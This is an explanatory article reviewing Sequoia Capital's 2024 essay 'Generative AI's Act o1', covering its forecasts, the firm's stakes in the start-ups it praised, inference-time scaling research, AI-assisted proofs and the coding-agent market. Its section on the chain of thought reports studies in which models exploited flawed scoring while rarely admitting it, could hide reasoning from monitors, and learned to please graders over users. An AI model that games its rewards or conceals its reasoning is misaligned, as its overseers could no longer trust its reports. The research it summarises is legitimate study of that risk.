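# Sequoia Capital's "Generative AI's Act o1": its claims about reasoning models and agents, and how they fared

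## What the essay argued and who wrote it

*Generative AI's Act o1* is an essay about where progress in artificial intelligence would come from next and which companies would profit from it. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published it on 9 October 2024, four weeks after OpenAI released a preview of its language model o1. They saw o1 as the start of a new stage in which models work through a problem before they answer. They argued that the best opportunities for new companies were in specialised products that use this ability.

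### The authors and the occasion

Sequoia is a venture capital firm, which means it buys stakes in young companies and hopes that a few of them grow very large. Don Valentine founded it in Menlo Park, California, in 1972, and it was among the first investors in Apple, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequoia Capital*, which says the firm managed $56.3 billion in 2024. Grady invests in companies that are past their earliest stage. The newsletter Newcomer reported that he later became one of the two partners who run the firm. Huang came to Sequoia from Goldman Sachs and private equity. In *Sonya Huang*, her profile on Sequoia's website, she recalls meeting OpenAI's team more than a year before ChatGPT and concluding that scaling up language models was equivalent to discovering fire.

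The preview version, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) described it as the first of a series trained to spend more time on a problem before responding. The company reported that its reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. It also acknowledged that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common uses in the near term. At its release, o1-preview ranked second among 71 models on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. By 2026 it had dropped to 151st of 247, according to Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page.

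Huang and Grady had written about the same market in each of the two previous autumns. Huang and Grady (2022) claimed in *Generative AI: A Creative New World* that models able to write, draw and code could make billions of workers at least 10% more efficient, and that widely used applications were about to appear. In 2023, Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two* claimed that the first year had brought mostly novelties and that the next products would solve a customer's whole problem. Each essay had an OpenAI model in its byline: GPT-3 in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024. Sequoia Capital listed o1 on its home page as the third author. Huang and Grady explained in a postscript to the 2022 essay that GPT-3 had produced whole sentences and paragraphs of it, but they did not explain what o1 contributed in 2024.

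Much of the essay's technical material goes back to an interview that Huang and Grady conducted shortly before it appeared, with three of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, for their podcast, Training Data. The episode, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, already contains the comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the remark that a person who does not know the capital of Bhutan cannot work it out by thinking. The researchers were at times more cautious than Huang and Grady are in the essay, which cites programming contests as a sign that o1 can think about problems in new ways. Lightman recalled a contest problem that o1 had persisted in solving by an odd method, but he did not consider this a stroke of genius. He supposed that the model did not know the usual solution and "banged its head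 until it found something else".

### Terms

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of building the model, it learns to predict the next token from a very large body of text. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question, one token at a time. The computation this takes is called inference-time compute. A reasoning model such as o1 uses more of it because it writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database and acting on the results.

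Investors divide the AI industry into layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, the chips and data centres supplied by Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. The next layer is the companies that train models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Developer tools help programmers build on that access. The application layer, at the top, consists of companies that sell finished products to end customers, such as a research assistant for lawyers. One company can work in several layers. OpenAI, for example, sells both access to its models and ChatGPT.

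### The argument

Huang and Grady start from the state of the model market and end with advice on where to invest:

1. The market for models is settling. Only groups with vast sums of capital remain in it: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compete hard on price, and a GPT-4 token cost 98% less than at the time of OpenAI's previous developer conference.
2. Reasoning at inference time is the next frontier. Pre-training yields quick answers from learned patterns. With o1, OpenAI showed that results also improve with the computation a model uses while answering, which gives the laboratories a second thing to scale.
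3. A general model cannot efficiently hold the reasoning of every trade. Scientists plan their work differently from software engineers, and engineers at one company differently from those at another. Researchers at the laboratories have no wish to learn such details, and it makes economic sense for them to sell API access and leave the rest to others.
4. Application companies therefore supply the missing reasoning, in the form of what Huang and Grady call cognitive architectures: code and model calls that follow the steps of a particular job.
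5. A company whose product can finish a job can charge for the finished job. Sierra, which makes customer service agents, collects a fee for each problem that its agents resolve.
6. The market for such companies is the market for services, worth trillions of dollars, where the move of software to the cloud was a $350 billion opportunity. Venture capital should therefore look first to applications.

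Nearly everything after the second step depends on the claim about general models and particular trades. If a laboratory's model could pick up the habits of a law firm or a hospital from a few documents and instructions, the application company would have much less to sell, and every advance in general reasoning would make its position worse. Huang and Grady come close to this objection near the end, where they observe that many cognitive architectures consist of clever techniques for getting more out of a model, and that these abilities were now moving into the models. They expected this to make applications more capable quickly, but it could also make some applications unnecessary.

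The difficulty of gathering real-world data in each field was supposed to prevent that, as was the laboratories' lack of interest in everyday business detail. The podcast offers only weak evidence of that lack of interest. Grady asked the researchers how much of the gap between a model's abilities and a real job OpenAI meant to close itself, and how much it would leave to companies using its API. Brown replied that the goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that no single application took priority over it. Lightman loosely described AGI by the share of economically valuable jobs that AI systems can do. A company with that goal may neglect products for law or customer service for years and still end up with a model that can do that work.

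In 2023, Huang and Grady listed the separation of model companies from application companies among their predictions that had not come true, because the most successful products for end users had so far come from companies that controlled their own models. They kept the prediction anyway. A year later, they wrote that models had largely failed to become breakout products, with ChatGPT as the notable exception.

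Huang and Grady were less certain about established software companies. Sequoia's limited partners, the institutions whose money it invests, had asked whether AI would destroy the cloud software companies it already owned. The firm at first answered no, because those companies could use the same models as any start-up and already had the customers and the data. By October 2024 the two were "no longer so sure". Turning a model into a dependable product took a lot of engineering, and they suspected that companies founded around AI might do it better. They compared this to the move to the cloud, which few makers of software for customers' own servers had survived. Their example was Day.ai, a start-up whose software builds a company's customer records from its email and calendar.

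### Forecasts, open questions and rhetoric

Several of the essay's claims are definite enough to test.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A few well-funded groups hold the model market, and tokens keep getting cheaper | Newcomers reach the front rank, or prices stop falling |
| Models reason better the more inference-time compute they get | Gains run out early on hard problems |
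| Demand for computing shifts from huge pre-training clusters toward inference | Training continues to absorb most new capacity |
| Model companies leave the detail of each trade to application companies | The laboratories' own products take those customers |
| AI companies charge for outcomes, not for each user | Charging by user or by usage remains the norm |
| About 20 application companies pass $1 billion in revenue | Far fewer do |

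Huang and Grady based the last figure on earlier technology shifts. By their count, the move to the cloud produced about 20 application companies of that size and the move to mobile phones about 20 more, and they suspected that AI would repeat the pattern. They expected something similar for developer tools, where the cloud had produced about 15. None of these forecasts has a deadline, so a shortfall at any point could mean that the companies need more time. Huang and Grady also hedged their forecast for multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task, writing that these "may begin to proliferate".

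Huang and Grady also raised questions they did not answer, such as whether a model that could think for days or decades would prove the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open conjecture about prime numbers. They looked forward to AI's "Move 37", named after a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that astonished human players. By this they meant the moment when a general system does something superhuman that feels like independent thought. That feeling was the only criterion they offered, and it is a poor one. They also described o1 as the first model with true general reasoning, but they named no test that earlier models had failed and o1 had passed, and they themselves noted that it was weaker at open-ended tasks such as writing.

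In a short newsletter piece titled *Sequoia Essay*, Levin called Sequoia's essay "pivotal" and summarized its main points, from System 2 reasoning to the prospect of AGI. The trade publication Machine Learning Times reprinted the essay's opening.

### Sequoia's stakes in the companies it praised

Huang and Grady hold up seven application companies as examples. Sequoia had already invested in six of them:

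- Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers. Sequoia led its $21 million Series A, the funding round that usually follows a start-up's first "seed" money, as Harvey (2023) announced in April of that year.
- Glean searches a company's internal documents and data. Sequoia co-led a $100 million round, described in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Glean*. It was still an investor a month before the essay, when the company's valuation reached $4.6 billion, according to Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Glean aiming to build the 'Google for Work,' raises $260M*.
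- Sierra had raised $110 million by February 2024 from investors led by Sequoia and Benchmark. A Sequoia partner, Ravi Gupta, sat on its board, as Robison (2024) reported in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*.
- Factory builds agents for software engineering. Factory (2024) announced a $15 million Series A led by Sequoia in June, less than four months before the essay.
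- XBOW automates penetration tests, the simulated attacks with which companies probe their own security. Sequoia led the seed round, by its own account in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW*, and CyberMaterial's *AI-Powered XBOW to Automate Pen-Testing* (2024) reported a $20 million investment from the firm that July.
- Day.ai was about a week old and had no code when a Sequoia partner flew out to discuss the idea, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Day.ai*. Sequoia then led the seed round. The company dates from 2023.

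Abridge, which drafts doctors' notes from their conversations with patients, is the exception. Fierce Healthcare did not list Sequoia among the investors in Abridge's $150 million round in February 2024, and Abridge (2025) did not list it among those in the next round.

Sequoia had also held a stake in OpenAI since 2021, and it lists both Grady and Huang as partners on that investment. So when they called o1 the most important model update of 2024, they were managing their firm's investment in the company that made it. They wrote openly as investors but didn't mention any of these holdings in the essay.

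The essay's examples are weak evidence for its argument. Sequoia had invested in nearly all of the companies before its partners cited them. An investor who believed the argument would naturally do so, and would know the companies better than most outsiders, but the essay includes no application company that had tried the same approach and failed. It also gives no study or figure to support its boldest claim about a product, that XBOW's automated tests match the most skilled human testers. Sequoia had funded XBOW three months earlier.

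Sequoia kept investing in the application companies. It took part in Factory's April 2026 round, which valued the company at $1.5 billion (Grinberg and Reyes, 2026, *Factory raises $150M Series C*), up from $120 million at its Series A. It also joined new rounds in XBOW, at more than $1 billion (Bloomberg, 2026, *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion*), and in Sierra, at $15 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round*). In a statement published by GIC, Grady said that Sequoia had co-led three rounds in Harvey, which is rare for the firm. He also joined Day.ai's board when Sequoia led its $20 million Series A (Upstarts Media, *This Startup Raised $20M From Sequoia To Build 'The Cursor Of CRM'*). These valuations reflect the expectations of investors, including Sequoia, and are weak evidence that customers are buying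 finished work.

Sequoia's investments in model companies fit the essay less well. Huang and Grady had described the model layer as a place for cloud companies and for financial investors too impressed by the science to care about the economics. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Sequoia, which had already invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, was preparing to invest in Anthropic as well. Huang's profile now lists Anthropic among her investments.

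## Inference-time compute and System 2 reasoning

Sequoia Capital's essay credits "the o1 paper" with discovering a new scaling law. The source is a blog post rather than a conventional paper. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports test results and describes the method in general terms, but omits the model's size, its training data and the algorithm.

### How o1 learned to reason

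OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Each attempt included the model's intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI reported that, during training, o1 got better at correcting its mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and dropping an approach that was not working. Huang and Grady wrote that this last habit, backtracking, emerges as inference-time compute grows, whereas OpenAI described it as developing earlier, during training.

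The best-known results come from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students:

| How o1 arrived at its answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 74% |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| The best of 1,000 attempts, ranked by a trained scoring function | 93% |

The 83% that OpenAI advertised at launch came from a stronger version of o1 than the one on sale, with each answer chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. The version on sale, o1-preview, solved 45% of the problems in one attempt and 57% by vote.

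### The comparison with AlphaGo

Huang and Grady used AlphaGo to explain what o1 does when it "stops and thinks". *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo worked. It first learned to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it searched many possible continuations several moves deep. A value function, in this case a second neural network, estimated who was likely to win from any position, and the search used these estimates to decide where to look further.

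AlphaGo's imitation of human games has a close parallel in language models, which learn to imitate text during pre-training. The parallel for search is more doubtful. In a single attempt, o1 writes one chain of thought, and when it changes course it adds more text to that chain. OpenAI's post doesn't describe a tree of alternatives. Ranking 1,000 attempts is closer to search, but the scoring function rates complete answers, whereas AlphaGo's value function rated games still in progress.

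The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a better test in January 2025, because it published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes giving a pre-trained model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. It saw no worked solutions at this stage, and nobody scored its intermediate steps. As training went on, its chains of thought grew longer and its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1, which also learned from some worked examples, reached 79.8%, about level with o1.

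DeepSeek's researchers had also tried the two missing parts of AlphaGo, and both attempts failed. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game has moves. When they limited the branches, the model got stuck on poor solutions, and they could not train a good enough value function to guide the search. Step-by-step scoring failed because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit the scorer. The researchers added that others might still make these methods work. R1 shows that a model can match o1 without AlphaGo's search or value function, though it does not reveal what OpenAI did.

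R1 needed a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a finished answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so they include at least one right answer about 40% of the time. A hundred attempts include one 99.4% of the time, but about 95 of those answers are wrong, and something has to pick out the right ones. Choosing the most common answer fails if one particular mistake appears more often than the right answer.

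OpenAI's programming results show how much selecting among a model's answers can improve its score. A version of o1 with extra training entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when it chose its submissions using test cases and a scoring function, compared with an average of 156 when it chose at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without selecting among its answers first, because the contest's grader picked out the best ones.

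Huang and Grady saw this difficulty. They wrote that o1 was weaker at writing because there is no obvious way to score the first draft of an essay, whereas code can be tested. They called the missing scoring method a value function, though their example of running code to see if it works is a verifier.

### The new scaling law

OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on the AIME climbing steadily as the model uses more compute to answer. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the compute. If ten times the compute raised accuracy by ten percentage points, a thirty-point gain would require a thousand times as much. OpenAI left the numbers off the axis, so outsiders could not work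 out the actual rate.

Ord also pointed out that running a model repeatedly and keeping any right answer produces a curve of much the same shape. He guessed that o1 did better than that but found little in the published data to prove it. But pre-training also has diminishing returns, and charts of it normally use a logarithmic axis too. The other half of the o1 chart, which Huang and Grady did not discuss, shows accuracy rising in the same way with more reinforcement learning, so the new law was partly about training.

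Ord's main example was o3, the successor to o1. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, o3 scored 88% at its most expensive setting, which cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person could do one for $3. He expected AI to take years, though probably fewer than six, to beat that score at a human price. Most of the price gap closed in one year. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at under $12 a puzzle, so a steep cost curve for one model is a poor guide to what the next will cost.

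Longer chains do not always help, however. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a mid-sized open model on only 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. When the model was about to stop, they could add the word "Wait" to make it continue. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, or two more of the 30 problems, before the gains levelled off. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal et al., 2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell as the chains grew longer. Splitting the same number of tokens across several separate attempts and taking a vote among the answers gave up to 20% higher accuracy.

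In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. One task asked how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added an irrelevant probability about their varieties. Claude models were more likely to be distracted the longer they reasoned. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to rely less on hours of study, a sensible predictor, and more on weaker ones. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. Because the researchers built the tasks to expose such failures, the results don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use. But they do disprove the essay's unqualified claim that a model reasons better the more inference-time compute it gets.

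A more basic doubt is whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds, in one case by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. This suggests that, after training, the models mostly just needed fewer attempts to find solutions they could already reach.

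Two groups disputed that reading. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include a given answer 63% of the time. When they counted only answers supported by sound reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied problems, and it solved some tasks that the original had failed in every attempt. Yue's result seems to hold for the short training runs of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about longer ones.

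### System 2 and the chain of thought

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the labels System 1 and System 2 for fast and slow thinking. They suit o1 well enough as shorthand for the gain from working through a problem before answering, but a reasoning model has no second system. It generates its chain of thought one token at a time, like all its output, and then generates the answer with that text in its context.

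Huang and Grady went further, writing that an audit of o1's chains suggests something that "actually resembles how humans think and reason". Few people could carry out such an audit, because OpenAI published some examples but hid the raw chains from users, who saw only a model-written summary. OpenAI itself hoped to use the chains to understand o1's reasoning, but only if they were faithful, meaning that they reported what actually led to the answer.

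A reasoning model's chain of thought often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In another experiment, models trained on tasks with a flaw in the scoring learned to exploit it more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks fewer than 2% of their chains of thought mentioned it.

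A model can easily use a hint of that kind without writing anything down, which limits what the experiment can prove. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the hints harder, so that a model had to calculate something before it could use them, and the calculation then appeared in the chain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference by reading the internal activity of two large open models. On easy factual questions, they could predict the final answer long before the written chain reached it, so much of the text was for show. On hard science questions, the prediction shifted as the chain went on, and written changes of mind mostly coincided with real ones.

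So the comparison with deliberate human thought holds best for problems too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Even there, the training may instil aims nobody intended. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader over their users or developers.

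### Models that think for days

Huang and Grady's question about very long thinking concerned the Riemann hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to *n* differs from its expected value by at most roughly the square root of *n*. It was still open at the end of 2025. As late as July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

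On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

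The answer to the essay's question is therefore yes, although Claude did not do it alone. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He was most amazed by a construction that Claude proposed to repeat about √X times for a sum of length X.

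OpenAI gave more detail about the time and computation behind an earlier success. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for some 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started and used about 130 billion output tokens. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

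Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million tokens. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The true figure could be well off, because OpenAI used a stronger internal model with unknown running costs, and the calculation leaves out input tokens and staff. But it is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's executives told reporters the cost was in the "millions of dollars".

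The 88 hours are also a small part of the effort. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours adds up to about a century of work, and the 130 billion tokens average 13 million per agent. OpenAI ran many agents at once for less than four days, rather than one model for a very long time as Huang and Grady had imagined.

Neither case can show how much the longer thinking contributed, because nobody has reported running the same models with a tenth of the time, with one agent, or without advice. OpenAI switched to a better version of its model partway through. Its staff also moved agents over from other problems, gave them the solution to a related question about the Euler equations, and passed useful ideas between groups. They had started after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two problems of this rank. On the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic had tried an earlier Claude in August and got a related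 result but no proof, so a better model, Alpöge's guidance or newly published mathematics could each have made the difference. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Guidance is not always necessary, though. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

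By the essay's own loose standard, these results amount to the "Move 37" that Huang and Grady were waiting for, a superhuman act that feels like independent thought. AlphaGo's move fitted that description because the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Claude's √X proposal is a close match, a single step that startled an expert and turned out to work. Alpöge is an Anthropic employee describing his company's product, but the proof does not depend on his word, and it settled a question open since 1859. The human guidance Claude received is a weaker objection than it looks, because AlphaGo had learned from human games. The essay also suggests that such a moment "may in fact be AGI", but that does not follow, because mathematics written in Lean comes with a nearly perfect verifier and most work has none.

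### Work without a verifier

Even within mathematics, reliability depends on the verifier. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that several AI results had needed retracting, but so far none with a Lean certificate.

The essay gave writing as an example of a weak spot, and OpenAI's data supported this. Human judges who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. The usual remedy is to train a second model to score answers in place of human judges. DeepSeek did this for R1's more open-ended training, using models of human preference where answers could not be checked.

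When a model stands in for a checker, its accuracy limits how much extra inference-time compute can help. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 4,729 judgements about which of two pieces of writing was better. Leading models, including ones that excel at reasoning, predicted these judgements barely better than chance. A model trained for the task agreed with 74% of them. When the researchers used it to choose among several drafts, experienced writers preferred its choice 66% of the time. Extra inference-time compute therefore produced a real gain on a task the essay described as hard to score, but the trained model is a much less reliable judge than a proof checker or a test suite.

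The results of business tasks are also often hard to check. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, a later essay on agents that work for long stretches, gives the example of an agent that needs 31 minutes to narrow a founder's search for a new employee to one person. The time is easy to measure, but it may take months to find out whether that person is the right choice. The essay concedes that agents sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

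Mathematicians now face a task of this kind with the Riemann proof. Within five days of Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and the shorter version passed every check (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. Rubinstein has been drafting one with models from three companies. By 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages, and its central inequality still depended on thirteen hypotheses that the draft did not prove.

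## The reasoning layer and the companies built on it

Huang and Grady divided the work of reasoning between two groups of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would build the reasoning layer, a general ability to work through problems, which they add to a pre-trained model largely through reinforcement learning. Application companies would add a cognitive architecture, the code and model calls that turn a user's request into a response.

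### Cognitive architectures

In Sequoia Capital's essay, a typical cognitive architecture has several models, a router that picks among them, a database the product searches for relevant documents, filters that enforce a company's rules, and code that follows the steps of the job.

The main example was Factory's "droids". To move a service from one backend system to another, a droid works out which pieces of code depend on which, proposes changes, adds tests and asks a person to review the work. After approval, it applies the changes to all the files in a development environment and merges the code if every test passes.

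Programmers at Factory decided the order of those steps in advance, whereas a model such as o1 chooses each next step as it writes its chain of thought, based on what it learned in training. Anthropic's *Building Effective Agents* (2024), published two months after the essay, drew this distinction. It called fixed sequences "workflows" and reserved "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own process. The distinction matters commercially because once a laboratory trains better planning into a model, every customer of that model gets it, while the steps in an application's code belong to the company that wrote them.

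Cognitive scientists have used the term "cognitive architecture" since the 1980s for programs that imitate the mind's fixed structure, such as Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Sumers and colleagues applied the idea to agents built on language models.

Huang and Grady took their looser meaning of "cognitive architecture" from the start-up world. Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, discussed custom cognitive architectures in the first episode of the podcast that Sequoia Capital started in 2024. His July 2024 blog post, *What Is a "Cognitive Architecture"?*, gives almost the same definition as the essay. Chase credited the phrase to Flo Crivello, another start-up founder. Sequoia had led LangChain's Series A in February 2024.

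### Why the value was supposed to go to applications

The claim that a general model cannot "efficiently" hold the reasoning of every trade is plausible as a claim about training, because the habits of individual firms are mostly private, they change, and one firm's rules contradict another's. But if a model can read them in the firm's documents, an application company has to offer something else, such as access to the right data, reliable checks, or someone who takes responsibility for the result.

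Checking each step of a job can make a model much more likely to complete it. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole job about 35% of the time. If a test catches every wrong step and the model gets one more try, it gets each step right 99% of the time and completes the job about 90% of the time. A better model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of jobs without checks and 99.9% with them. Over a thousand jobs, checks would cut the better model's failures from about 96 to one, even though its higher accuracy makes them look less necessary.

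Other parts of a cognitive architecture are less durable. Huang and Grady acknowledged that most cognitive architectures incorporated "unhobbling" techniques, which models were absorbing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had used the word in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. The more a product depends on these techniques, the less its maker has left to sell once a new model absorbs them. Huang and Grady did not estimate how much of a typical product consisted of these techniques.

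### Coding agents

Software engineering was the first test of the argument, and a hard one for application companies. Researchers at the laboratories write code themselves, and automatic tests make it easy to train models to code. If application companies lost in software, that would be weaker evidence that they would lose in law or medicine, where the laboratories have neither advantage.

Besides offering their models through an API, the laboratories released their own coding agents. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, four months after the essay, and OpenAI launched Codex that spring. Both read a company's code, edit files and run tests, much as Factory's droids do.

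At the end of 2025 the contest was close. Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in November, six months after its general release. Cursor, an independent code editor with a built-in agent, announced the same figure that month, and investors valued it at $29.3 billion. Cognition was much smaller, with $73 million in annualized revenue from its coding agent Devin in June. OpenAI had published no comparable figure for Codex.

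But the independents depended on their competitors' models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the code editor Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition bought what remained. Cursor released its own coding model that October.

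In April 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, secured the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race*). It chose to buy Cursor to strengthen xAI (Bonifacic, 2026, *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*), and the deal closed in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run, and cited the new Grok 4.6 as an early joint result.

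Both sides can cite this sale. Cursor was worth about $400 million when Huang and Grady wrote, so an application company grew 150-fold in value. Its buyer already had models and chips, and was still willing to pay $60 billion for a product that programmers liked. But Cursor, the most successful independent company in the field, decided that it needed to train models on a scale it could not afford alone, which is the opposite of the division of labour that Huang and Grady described.

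Stronger models have also made much of the hand-built tooling around them unnecessary. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang and colleagues at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo custom commands for searching and editing code. It fixed 18% of 300 real software problems, compared with 11% with only an ordinary command line. In July 2025 members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and no special commands. With a newer model, it fixed 65% of a related set of 500 problems. The developers wrote that much of their earlier work on tools was no longer needed.

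There is also good evidence on the other side. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. Factory reported in September 2025 that its Droid agent scored 58.8% with one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Claude Code, also using an Opus model, scored 43.2%. Factory had an interest in publicising this result, and benchmark scores may not reflect performance on a customer's codebase. Still, on this test, an outside company got more out of Anthropic's models than Anthropic's own product did.

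An independent company can also switch models when a better one appears, a freedom Anthropic is unlikely to give Claude Code's customers to the same degree. The laboratories can train a model inside the product customers will use, and they don't pay a competitor's margin on every token. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, with driving the company's growth in 2026. That is a commentator's judgement, and Anthropic's revenue also includes API sales to application companies. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that laboratories would find it economically rational to leave products to others.

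### Four alliances

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, undercut Huang and Grady's view that the model market had settled among four groups. R1 was about level with o1 four months after o1-preview came out, and DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, rather than from a cloud company. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of R1's base model at $5.6 million, but that leaves out earlier experiments and chip purchases, so it is a poor estimate of what a newcomer would have to spend.

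Meta, one of the four, lost ground. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. By October 2026, Parekh had listed Meta's Muse among several products following Anthropic's. The list also included a "Cursor-driven Grok" from xAI, a company that Huang and Grady had left out.

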